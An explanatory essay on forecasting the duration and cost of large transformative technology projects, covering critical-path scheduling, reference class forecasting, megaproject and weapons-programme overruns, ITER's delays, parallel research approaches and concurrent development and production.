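# How long large transformative technology projects take, and what it would cost to finish them quickly

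## What sets the duration of a large technology project

A transformative project is a technology project that, if it succeeded, would change what an economy can make or what living things can do, rather than just add another product to the market. Three proposals show the range. A nanofactory would make large products by putting atoms or small molecules in chosen places. A gene edit spread through a wild population would start with researchers changing the DNA of a few organisms, such as mosquitoes, and end with nearly all of their wild relatives carrying the change. In an industry run by robots, machines would do the mining, manufacturing and construction, including building more robots.

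How long a large technology project takes depends partly on money and effort, and partly on processes that money can barely speed up, such as mosquitoes breeding or concrete hardening. Forecasters disagree widely about the dates, in part because they are predicting different events.

### The first working version and the scale-up

A technology reaches its first working version when it does its job once, at any cost. Scale-up is the growth from there to an output large enough to matter to a country or the world. Someone who says nanofactories are ten years off may not disagree with someone who says fifty, because the first may mean a single device on a laboratory bench and the second a noticeable share of world manufacturing.

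In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) blames many bad predictions on people who jump between time scales. Brooks estimates that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if there are many false starts. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption has its own time scale, and Brooks thinks that reshaping the world's economy takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime". Software has an advantage at this stage because extra copies cost nothing to manufacture. Robots lack this advantage, though a gene edit that parents pass to their offspring would partly share it. Narayanan and Kapoor, as their critic summarises them in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also give AI methods, applications and adoption different timescales, and they expect slow economic effects.

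Brooks's estimate is a practitioner's judgement. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured the time taken by 13 technologies, mostly in energy and consumer electronics. It counted from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use (or the generating capacity, for power stations) first reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, with the LCD television quickest at 20 and the car slowest at 69.

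Gross and colleagues also split each technology's timeline at the year of market introduction. The median was 18 years both before and after that year (medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole), but individual cases varied widely. Solar panels took 37 years to get from the laboratory to the market, while the compact fluorescent bulb took five. The video recorder went from market introduction to widespread use in eight years, while the car took 46.

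A prototype that passes its laboratory test is already a first working version, or nearly one, so almost all of those 32 years came after the technology first worked. The figure probably understates how long a new project would take. The researchers chose only technologies that succeeded, and for most of them they measured adoption in one early national market rather than worldwide. Where a technology was still spreading, they took its current level as the peak, which shortens the measured time. They also left out the time spent on earlier science. For solar power, physicists had established the photovoltaic effect in the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954.

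### The duration as a sum

If every stage waits for the one before, the duration of a project is a sum of five terms:

total duration = basic research + (number of design cycles × cycle length) + construction + approval + (number of doublings × doubling time)

Basic research establishes whether the technology is possible and by what route. A design cycle is one round of designing, building and testing a version and learning from it. Construction covers the plant needed for production, and approval covers permits, licences and safety trials. Approval can take longer than everything else. Gross and colleagues found that combined cycle gas turbines (an efficient type of gas-fired power station) took five years to reach widespread use in Britain, but only after a 15-year moratorium on generating electricity from gas.

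The last term measures scale-up in doublings, because a growing industry tends to grow each year in proportion to its size, at least early on. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the growth required. A 1,000-fold increase takes about 10 doublings, and a million-fold increase takes only about 20.

Suppose a project has completed its basic research. Its engineers need 10 design cycles of 6 months each, or 5 years. Construction takes 2 years and approval takes 1 year. Output must then grow 1,000-fold, which takes 10 more years if it doubles every year. These stages take 18 years in total.

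Suppose the tenth design cycle produces the first working version at the end of year 5, as an optimist had predicted. By the end of year 13, output has doubled five times but is still about 3% of the target. It doesn't reach half the target until the end of year 17. For most of the project's life, an observer could reasonably dismiss it as a disappointment.

The sum also shows where extra speed is worth having:

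| Change to the invented project | Total (years) | Saved (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 0 |
| Approval takes half as long | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Construction takes half as long | 17 | 1 |
| Each design cycle takes half as long | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Output doubles twice as fast | 13 | 5 |
| Design takes no time at all | 13 | 5 |

Halving the length of the design cycle saves 2.5 years. Halving the doubling time saves 5 years, which is as much as engineers could save even if they got the design right instantly.

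These results depend on the invented numbers, and one doubling a year is fast for heavy industry. Gross and colleagues cite Kramer and Haigh's finding that new energy sources grew by about 25% a year in their early decades. At that rate output doubles roughly every 3.1 years, so a 1,000-fold scale-up takes 31 years and the invented project takes 39. Kramer and Haigh also found that growth changed from exponential to linear once a source supplied about 1% of the world's primary energy. Assuming a constant doubling time therefore needs justification in each case, especially for the last few doublings, when the industry is large.

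### Why overlapping steps do not add

Adding up the lengths of the stages overstates a project's duration when stages overlap. A step is serial if it cannot start until an earlier step has ended. Builders, for example, must put up the forms before they pour the concrete. Design cycles are mostly serial because each new version draws on the test results of the last. Approval and construction may be able to overlap. If regulators in the hypothetical project can review the application during the two years of construction, the one year of approval adds no time, and the project takes 17 years instead of 18.

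The general rule dates from the 1950s, when the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand looked for a way to schedule engineering projects by computer. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, drew each job as an arrow. Arrows meet at events, the moments when some jobs end and others can begin. For each event they calculated

earliest date of an event = the largest value of (earliest date of the preceding event + duration of the job between them)

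taken over all the jobs that lead into it. Working forward through the diagram gives the earliest possible end of the project. The chain of jobs with no time to spare is the critical path, and a delay to any job on it delays the whole project. In GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the audit agency of the US Congress, the critical path is simply the path of longest duration, which fixes the earliest completion date. Jobs elsewhere have float, meaning that they can slip a little without harm.

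GAO's *Appendix IV* gives the example of a newly built house. Workers must set the electricity, gas and water meters (1 day each), then test the electrical system (2 days), the furnace and air conditioner (1 day) and the plumbing (2 days). The durations add up to 8 days, but the house can be ready in 3 because different workers can set all three meters on the first day and start all three tests on the second. A faster furnace test would not finish the house sooner, because that test already has a day of float. Nor would a faster plumbing test, unless the electrical test were also faster.

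This is why spending evenly on every job is a poor way to speed up a project. When DuPont engineers tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Kelley and Walker calculated that the plant could open two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for a 1% rise in variable direct cost. These results were only calculations, since DuPont did not run the construction by the new schedules. Kelley and Walker also conceded that the first two months might only reflect errors or padding in the original estimate.

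Any such saving has a limit. Each job has what Kelley and Walker called a crash duration, the shortest time in which it can be done. And as planners shorten the critical path, other paths become critical, which is why GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to check near-critical paths. In the invented project with approval running alongside construction, if the builders cut their two years to six months, the project finishes only one year sooner because it still has to wait for approval.

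The simplest version of the critical path method, as eCampusOntario's *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* explains, includes no resource limits except those implied by the order of the jobs. This is a weakness for ambitious projects, because two jobs that look parallel on the diagram may need the same crew. In one case that Kelley and Walker describe, the schedule required 27 mechanics when 8 were available, and using only 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

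The other weakness is that nobody knows in advance how long research will take. Kelley and Walker treated uncertain durations as random variables, but they could not settle on a good measure of how critical an uncertain job is. Uncertainty also means that schedules built from average durations tend to be too short, even if every average is correct. Suppose two parallel jobs are each equally likely to take 2 years or 4, independently of one another. Each takes 3 years on average, but the project must wait for the slower one, which takes 4 years in three cases out of four, so the average wait is 3.5 years. More parallel jobs make the average wait longer.

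### What could shorten each term

Four inputs might shorten a project: capital, human labour, AI research labour and computing power. AI research labour is research done by AI systems, measured by the number of human researchers it replaces. The inputs affect different parts of the project's duration, so a large increase in one can leave most of the schedule unchanged.

Capital most directly speeds up construction and scale-up, by paying for extra shifts, duplicate equipment and several factories at once. More human labour can help with every term, up to a point. Kelley and Walker give the example of a job that could use ten men in a space with room for five. Extra staff speed up approval when the delay is a backlog of paperwork, but help much less when the regulator wants to see what happens to patients, or to an ecosystem, over several years.

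AI research labour would mainly speed up basic research and the thinking part of each design cycle. The time saved per cycle depends on how much of it is spent thinking. Suppose each 6-month cycle in the invented project has 2 months of analysis and design, then 4 months of building and testing. Infinitely fast researchers would cut the cycle to 4 months. Over ten cycles that would save 20 months, so an 18-year project would still take more than 16 years.

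Better researchers might also need fewer cycles, and this could matter more than speed. Computing power can help here because it runs the AI systems and the simulations that can replace some physical tests. If simulation made half of the ten cycles unnecessary, it would save 2.5 years. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge behind it, so simulations may be least reliable for projects at the edge of what anyone understands.

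The doubling time is the hardest term to shorten for some projects and perhaps the easiest for others. An inherited gene edit cannot spread faster than the organism breeds, whatever the budget. For robots that build robots, the doubling time depends on how long the machines take to produce their own replacements, along with the mines, power stations and factories they need.

### Comparing costs from different eras

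Expensive past projects can help estimate the cost of finishing a project quickly, but their prices must first be converted to today's money. The result depends heavily on the method, as Officer and Williamson show in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*. The Empire State Building cost about $41 million in 1931. Adjusted for inflation, that was $507 million in 2011 dollars. But a project that took the same share of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2011 would have cost $8.09 billion, sixteen times as much. The inflation adjustment gives the cost of the same bundle of goods and services today, while the share of GDP measures how much of the country's output went into the building.

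For very large projects, the most useful share is the peak share of GDP, which is spending in the most expensive year divided by the country's output that year. Total cost can be a poor guide to how intense an effort was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the wartime atomic bomb project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars and the Moon landings cost $98 billion, but both peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Federal research on energy technology cost more than either, at $118 billion, but the government spread the spending over 35 years, and it peaked at only 0.1%.

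Neither measure can replace the other. A sponsor can use the cost at today's prices to judge whether it could pay, while a private company has little use for a percentage of GDP. The peak share of GDP shows how large an effort a country made, and so what it might be willing to do again. It is a poor guide to how much work the money bought, because the economy has grown. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one today, 0.4% is $120 billion a year.

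## How long comparable projects have taken

A forecast made by adding up a project's stages is only as good as the estimate for each stage, and people tend to estimate their own projects badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw this on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the team still needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also rated his own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

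In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story to contrast two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the project, such as its tasks, staff and foreseeable obstacles. Those who take the outside view ignore these details and base the forecast on how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that people who take the inside view usually underestimate the time and cost of their plans, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. People can make this error even when they know the statistics. The curriculum expert already knew how the earlier teams had fared when he wrote down 30 months or less.

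### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky outlined it in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, developed it for public works. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past projects similar enough to the new one for their results to serve as its forecast. It should be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
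2. Collect the results of all the projects in the class and rank them from best to worst.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. With no other information, the median is the central forecast. A sponsor who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time should plan for the 80th percentile.
4. Adjust the forecast only for documented differences between the new project and the class.

Flyvbjerg lists only the first three steps, but the curriculum story shows why the fourth matters. Nearly every team believes it is better than its predecessors, so that belief alone is weak evidence that it will finish sooner. Evidence that earlier teams with a particular advantage finished sooner would be stronger. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes several formal ways to make such adjustments. The forecaster starts with the distribution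 for the class and updates it with evidence about the project. In one simulation, forecasts that combined the two had a smaller error than forecasts from either the class or a model of the project alone.

The method is useful only if planners' errors tend in one direction, as they do in Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames both optimism and deliberate deception, since a sponsor who understates the cost is more likely to get approval. Cantarelli and colleagues report that other researchers attribute much of the overrun to complexity and honest error. A forecaster can use the method without settling this dispute, because the past results include the overruns whatever caused them.

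Tests of the method mostly favour it, according to the same review, though most concern cost rather than time. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, it did best before detailed designs existed. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it because the agency's own forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have prevented some bad investments but also blocked some good ones, and would not have improved economic performance overall.

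### Which projects run late

Flyvbjerg's database has grown from 259 projects to more than 16,000. Only one project in 200 finished on time, on budget and with the promised benefits, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023), a review of Flyvbjerg's book with the journalist Dan Gardner. The publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *How Big Things Get Done*, reports that 92% of megaprojects miss their budget, their schedule or both.

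These averages combine types of project with very different overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues report mean cost overruns of 157% for the Olympic Games, 96% for dams, 73% for information technology and 40% for rail. Nuclear power stations run on average 120% over budget and 65% over schedule, according to a passage from the book in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Solar and wind farms are among the projects least prone to overruns.

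Flyvbjerg's explanation is modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so workers repeat the same job many times and can learn from mistakes on one row before they start the next. Nuclear builders get far fewer chances to learn, because each station is huge and countries build few of them. Modularity can also help with large structures. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) gives the example of China's railways, which use standard designs for everything from tracks to viaducts.

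The argument is plausible, but it applies better to scaling up a technology than to inventing one. Crews can install solar panels on schedule because engineers spent decades developing the panels. Similarly, a robot factory or a nanofactory might be easy to copy once someone had built a good one, but the first could still be finished very late.

The database also has gaps. *Notes on How Big Things Get Done*, a reader's summary, says the book mentions the database several times but doesn't explain it in much depth. Data on individual Chinese projects are hard to obtain, according to CleanTechnica's *Adventures In Missing The Point* (2023). This is a serious gap for estimating how fast a country can build, because China has built so much recently. Schedule overruns also measure delay against a plan, so a slow project with a cautious plan can look better than a fast project with an unrealistic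 one.

### Weapons, medicines and energy technologies

Weapons programmes are a useful comparison for ambitious technology because they combine research, testing and production, usually with a rich sponsor. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 43 major American programmes that had delivered a first usable capability, meaning that some military units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took 11 years on average to reach that point, and another 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take more than 12. Full production may still be years away at that stage.

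The average for unfinished programmes will probably rise. It leaves out six that have not yet set a new delivery date, most of them because of long delays. Others have kept their delivery dates but postponed the tests that must come first. *Buying for the Right Battle* (Etemadi, 2020) gives a shorter average of about eight years for programmes active between 2007 and 2018. Etemadi counted from the date a programme was approved for engineering development, after much of the early research. Etemadi also notes that special rapid offices can deliver interim equipment within two years, though they compete with other programmes for money and priority.

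By the usual rule of thumb, new medicines take 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. Energy technologies look slower still, with the median of 32 years that Gross and colleagues found, but that figure includes the time until a technology is in wide use. The figures for weapons stop at a first usable version, and those for medicines stop at approval. A transformative project that reached wide use in 10 years would therefore take only about as long as a typical fighter aircraft or drug takes to reach these earlier stages.

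### ITER

ITER, a first-of-a-kind experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, is now expected to take 28 years to begin operating instead of roughly 10. The organisation behind it dates from 2006, and the original plan was to begin operating in about 2016. The present target is 2034.

ITER's delay depends on which plan it is measured against. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, counts 18 years from the original date. *Fusion nucléaire* (2026), in the French engineering magazine Techniques de l'Ingénieur, counts eight, from a later plan for 2025 to a new date of 2033 at the earliest. Each time managers replace a schedule, the recorded delay shrinks, so a reference class should measure delays from the original plan.

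Some of the delay came from a fault that nobody found until assembly had begun. Sözcü reports that leak tests in late 2021 revealed cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which protects the magnets from heat. The cracks came from mechanical stress during bending and welding, combined with traces of chlorine left from silver plating. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, and workers had to lift out a section of the reactor they had already installed. The delay reportedly adds about €5 billion to the project's cost.

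Assembly has recently gone better. In July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine reactor modules into place, almost half a year ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The last module should follow in mid-2027. The faster pace fits Flyvbjerg's argument about repetition, since the modules are nearly identical, although the 2024 schedule is easier to beat than the original one.

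Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that the head of Russia's nuclear company says ITER's reactor complex is 85% built. But ITER is not scheduled to start experiments with hydrogen and deuterium until 2034, still eight years away. It is due to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and to begin using deuterium and tritium, the intended fusion fuel, in 2039. Even if everything works, ITER will be an experiment, and commercial fusion power stations would come later.

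### A forecast for a five-year plan

In *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, Williamson (2014) compared the actual schedules of 108 American weapons programmes in a 1994 data set with their first available plans. About 8% finished early, 32% on time and 60% late. The median schedule overrun was 7.7%, the mean was 18.1% and the worst was 150%.

The median gives a duration of 5 × 1.077, or about 5.4 years.

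Williamson did not publish the 80th percentile, but it can be estimated. If the early programmes count as on time, the late ones must have averaged an overrun of 18.1 ÷ 0.602, or about 30%, to produce the overall mean. Assume that their overruns follow an exponential distribution, in which small delays are common and long ones are increasingly rare. This assumption implies a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for the whole sample, close to the 29 that Williamson reports. Then

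80th percentile of overrun = 30% × ln(60.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 33%

because 60.2% of all programmes were late and the aim is to find the overrun that only 20% exceeded. The developer should therefore allow 5 × 1.33, or about 6.7 years, for an 80% chance of finishing in time. The worst programme in the sample would turn the five-year plan into 12.5 years.

Such a forecast may look reassuring, but much depends on the class. *Acquisition of Contemporary Tactical Munitions*, by Gogerty, Miller and colleagues (1990), found an average slip of 48% in the development of 19 American missiles and other munitions. Upgrades to existing munitions slipped about as much as new designs, so calling a project a mere improvement is a weak reason for a shorter forecast. The table applies average overruns from several classes to the same plan:

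| Reference class | Average overrun | Five-year plan becomes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons programmes, 1994 data | 18% | 5.9 years | Williamson |
| Transport projects | 23% | 6.2 years | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Dams | 45% | 7.3 years | Cantarelli and colleagues |
| Tactical munitions | 48% | 7.4 years | Gogerty and colleagues |
| Nuclear power stations | 65% | 8.3 years | energyskeptic |
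| Hydroelectric projects | 74% | 8.7 years | Cantarelli and colleagues |

Even similar classes can have quite different averages. Dams and hydroelectric projects overlap heavily, but their averages differ by almost 30 percentage points because they come from different studies. Narrowing the class doesn't always help, since it leaves fewer projects to learn from. ITER's overrun of about 180% is outside Williamson's range.

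Adding a percentage overrun to a plan also keeps the plan's assumptions. Military planners usually know roughly what they intend to build and have experience of building something like it. An inventor who promises a nanofactory in five years has neither advantage, and adding 33% to the promise doesn't make up for that. Five years would be much shorter than the total time a typical weapons programme takes. When a plan differs that much from similar projects, their total time is the safer guide unless the planners have a documented reason to expect theirs to be twice as fast.

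### Where the method can mislead

Famous successes distort a forecaster's choice of reference class. The Manhattan Project comes to mind easily because it worked, while few people outside the US Air Force remember OCX, a control system for navigation satellites. According to GAO, OCX had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion when an Air Force official recommended cancelling it in late 2025. A forecaster can avoid this distortion by defining the class by what people knew at the start. For a new crash programme, a fair class would be "large, urgent government weapons projects" rather than "projects like the Manhattan Project", which is likely to include only those that succeeded.

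Abandoned projects cause a subtler error, because they have no final duration and drop out of the average. Suppose that one in four projects like the developer's is abandoned, and that the others follow Williamson's distribution. Half of all the projects will have finished only when two-thirds of the survivors have, so the median rises from 5.4 years to about 5.9. The share that has finished never reaches 80%, because only 75% of projects are ever completed. A forecast should therefore give the chance of success as well as the expected duration of a successful project. Missing records can cause a similar problem. Williamson had data on 244 programmes but could calculate the schedule change for fewer than half of them.

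A project done largely by AI may not belong to any existing reference class. Past overruns occurred on projects run by human teams, who forget things, change jobs and wait for meetings, and who may have understated the schedule to win approval. AI systems might plan more honestly and could run far more design work in parallel, but they might also fail in new ways. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Both limitations are relevant to transformative projects, which are unfamiliar almost by definition.

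One reply is to apply the method to each stage separately. AI may have no track record in running a research programme, but physical construction and approval still belong to classes of work with known results. Suppose the five-year plan has two years of design, then two of construction, then one of approval, and AI cuts the design work to one year. If construction overruns by 65%, like an average nuclear power station, it takes 3.3 years, and the whole project takes 5.3 years, which is still longer than planned despite the year saved on design.

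This reply is strongest for the first plants, which human crews will probably build under existing rules. It is weaker if robots take over construction or governments change how they grant approval, because the old results would then come from a process no longer in use. But those changes are forecasts too, and a planner who relies on them should count the time they take as part of the project.

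## What extra money can and cannot speed up

A sponsor can spend money to finish a project sooner in two main ways. It can fund several approaches to the same problem at once instead of trying them in turn, or it can start production or construction before development is finished, which is called concurrency. In both cases, the sponsor pays for work that may prove useless.

### Trying many approaches at once

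Some research problems have many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. By one account, Thomas Edison tested 1,600 filament materials before he found one that suited his light bulb. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) uses this example to introduce a model of what it costs to speed up such a search.

Scherer began by assuming that every approach has the same chance of success, costs the same and takes one period. He also assumed that approaches succeed or fail independently and that one success is enough. If there are ten approaches with a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 89%. Running all ten at once takes one period and costs ten times as much as a single approach. Running them in turn could take ten periods, but the team can stop at the first success, so it pays for only about 4.5 approaches on average.

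Under these assumptions, Scherer proved that expected cost rises at an increasing rate as the schedule gets shorter. Rushing also adds more to the cost when the sponsor wants to be surer of success. Running all the approaches in one period costs about 1.4 times as much as spreading them evenly over 25 periods if the sponsor wants a 50% chance of success, 2.5 times as much for 90% and 4.3 times as much for 99%.

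Better scheduling recovers little of this. If a sponsor spreads 60 approaches over six periods, and each approach has a 5% chance of success, the cheapest plan tries 6 in the first period and builds up to 17 in the last, because an early success lets the sponsor skip the larger rounds. This plan saves only 3.3% compared with trying 10 in every period.

These results are theoretical. Scherer pointed out that the real trade-off is very hard to measure because hardly anyone runs the same research project twice at different speeds.

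### A simplified version of the model

The trade-off is easier to see in a simplified version, which is not Scherer's own. Here the sponsor has an unlimited supply of approaches and keeps going until one works, whereas Scherer's sponsor gives up after a fixed number. The sponsor runs n approaches in every round, and each one costs c and has a probability p of success.

A round fails only if all n approaches fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If every round has the same chance of success, the average number of rounds needed is one divided by that chance:

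expected rounds = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Each round costs nc, so

expected cost = nc / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

With a 10% chance of success per approach, the results are:

| Approaches per round | Expected rounds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10c |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.2c |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8c |
| 50 | 1.005 | 50.3c |

Trying five approaches at a time instead of one saves 7.6 rounds for an extra 2.2c, or about 0.3c per round saved. Going from 5 to 20 saves another 1.3 rounds at about 8c each. Going from 20 to 50 saves about an eighth of a round, at more than 200c per round. The cost per round saved climbs because the sponsor must also pay for all the approaches that ran alongside the successful one.

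Extra money cannot reduce the expected time below one round. If a round is a five-year field trial, the answer takes at least five years, even if the sponsor runs a thousand trials at once.

Trying several approaches at once raises the total cost least, in percentage terms, when each one is unlikely to succeed. If each approach has a 1% chance of success, trying ten at a time instead of one cuts the expected search from 100 rounds to about 10.5 and raises the expected cost by only 5%. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel approaches when the advance sought is large, the best route is unknown, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, which pursued several routes to fissile material at once.

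Scherer found that the larger the benefits per period from success, the more approaches the sponsor should run in each period. In the simplified version, where each approach has a 10% chance of success, the best number to run at a time is 4 if each round of delay costs the sponsor as much as one approach. The best number rises to 11 if delay costs ten times as much and to 25 if it costs a hundred times as much, so even great urgency doesn't justify unlimited spending.

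### When more approaches do not help

The model overstates the chance of success if the approaches can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the principle behind all of them is wrong. If the principle is right, each approach has a 20% chance of working, so each has a 10% chance overall. Twenty independent approaches with that 10% chance would produce at least one success in the first round 88% of the time, but twenty that share the principle would do so only 49% of the time. Adding more approaches could not raise this above 50%.

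Scherer thought this kind of problem was likely within a single organisation, where parallel teams tend to follow the ideas their leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a missile's warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry. Twenty teams working for the same director may therefore improve the odds of success much less than twenty independent teams would.

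The sponsor may also run out of candidates. Edison could test another material, but a very ambitious machine may have only a handful of serious designs. Five designs with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one works, and more money can't add a sixth if nobody has thought of one. Scherer showed that running designs together also saves less time when some are more promising than others, because a team that tries them one at a time can start with the best and often needs to go no further. The model also holds only if the sponsor can staff every approach equally well, which is doubtful if a project adds researchers quickly.

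The most serious limit on speeding up an ambitious project is that the team must often learn from one attempt before making the next. Scherer's model can include this learning, but only a patient sponsor benefits from it, because a team that runs every attempt in the first period learns the lessons too late to use them.

The invented project from earlier needed ten design cycles of six months. If each cycle has to solve a problem that the next one builds on, and each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, then making one attempt at a time would take an average of 100 six-month rounds, or 50 years. Making twenty attempts at a time would cut the average to 11.4 rounds, or 5.7 years, for a little over twice the cost. An unlimited budget could save only another 0.7 years, because ten cycles in a row take at least five years.

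Scherer also gave reasons why parallel work might be cheaper than the model implies. Teams working at the same time can exchange ideas, some equipment and specialists are available on good terms only to a large programme, and competition may make people try harder. Speeding up a very slow project modestly might therefore reduce its cost. Scherer doubted that these effects were strong enough to reverse the general rule, though he conceded there was little evidence. He argued that teams learn more from finished attempts than from those still under way, that small projects can hire consultants and outside laboratories, and that competition works best with only a few rivals.

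Parallel work can also produce a better result. If a sponsor runs 50 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 10% chance that five or more do. This gives a sponsor who wants the best available solution, not just an adequate one, an extra reason to run many approaches at once.

### Starting production early

Concurrency saves time once there is a design to build. The US Air Force general Bernard Schriever coined the term in 1958 for the ballistic missile programme, according to Foote's *History of Concurrency* (1986). The term originally meant a whole approach to managing the most urgent weapons, but by the 1980s most people used it only for the overlap of development and production.

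In the same invented project, design takes five years and construction takes two, so the plant is ready after seven. If builders start at the end of year 4, it could be ready after six. But if the final design tests reveal a flaw, and the builders need six months to clear away their work before starting again, the plant is ready after seven and a half years. If the chance of such a flaw is one in three, then on average the early start saves six months and wastes about a sixth of the construction budget, not counting the cost of demolition.

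The risk is much smaller when the early work doesn't depend on the unfinished design. *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the US Navy by the research organisation CNA, gives the example of a ship's mast. A shipyard shouldn't build the mast before engineers have chosen its antennas, but it can safely build it if only the engine room design is unfinished. When the work does depend on a late design, the delay can grow. Some shipyards can deliver ships only in ice-free water, so design material that arrives a few days or weeks late can delay a ship by two or three months.

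Weapons programmes that began production before testing was complete have had mixed results. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, describes two that went badly. The Pentagon approved production of the B-1B bomber about three years before development testing was due to end, and serious faults in its defensive electronics emerged several years after production began. The DIVAD anti-aircraft gun programme ended in 1985 because tests had raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, but the Army had already bought 146 of them. By contrast, the Pershing I missile met its main goals without significant delays or cost increases, although its managers had approved production more than two years before field testing began.

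Official advice varied just as widely. As Foote recounts, in 1970 a government panel recommended a general rule against concurrency, but in 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called concurrency highly desirable for weapons that the government clearly intended to deploy. The board had reviewed 62 programmes and found no correlation between concurrency and whether they met their goals for cost, schedule or performance. Glass could not check this result because the board had not published detailed data or definitions.

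### What the studies of concurrency found

Glass examined 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces. He measured concurrency as the share of the initial operational testing period (field tests under realistic conditions) scheduled for after the approval of initial production.

Glass measured cost growth by comparing each weapon's latest unit cost with the original estimate, after adjusting for inflation and changes in the number ordered. He measured delay as the slip in the date of first military use, expressed as a percentage of the planned time from full-scale development to first use.

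| Concurrency | Programmes | Average unit cost, as % of original estimate | Average delay, as % of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Costs grew more in the more concurrent groups, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. In a sample of 14, a correlation this strong would appear by chance almost one time in five. The most concurrent group's average depends heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, whose unit cost rose to more than five times the estimate. Without it, that average falls to 208%, below the medium group's. The correlation between concurrency and delay was only 0.12.

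Birchler and colleagues used a different measure because they could not get testing dates for enough programmes. They calculated the share of research and development funding that Congress authorised in the same years as funding for production, leaving out the last 5% of development money, which mostly pays for later updates. They kept the 28 of 43 mature programmes that had usable data. They adjusted cost growth for inflation and changes in quantity, since later units usually cost less than earlier ones.

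Officials had told Birchler and colleagues that both too little and too much overlap between development and production would be expensive, which would produce a U-shaped cost curve. They looked for this curve using planned overlap, actual overlap and the difference between the two, and found no reliable pattern. The closest fit linked growth in development costs to overlap beyond the plan, but it depended largely on one extreme programme. Even a reliable link would be hard to interpret, because a programme in trouble may keep spending on development after production starts, in which case the trouble would have caused the overlap.

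One result pointed in the opposite direction from the CBO study. After Birchler and colleagues excluded an extreme case, programmes with less than 30% planned overlap had average production cost growth of about 110%, compared with about 50% for those above 30%. The difference was statistically significant, but they had chosen the 30% dividing line after seeing the data, which makes it look more certain than it is. Overlap may have saved money by keeping teams together and shortening the work. Or managers may have planned more overlap for designs they already trusted, in which case those programmes could have had lower cost growth even if overlap itself increased it.

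Birchler and colleagues concluded that there was no valid reason to avoid funding development and production in the same year. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Their measure can count development work on a future version as overlap, and it doesn't account for the risk of building a factory while the product is still changing. They also found no pattern in 28 very different programmes, which is only weak evidence that none exists. In their 2011 paper in Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal*, they called the existing literature "surprisingly thin". They had found only two earlier studies of the correlation, one by the CBO and one by the research organisation RAND that dealt mainly with other causes of cost growth. Both studies found a very weak correlation.

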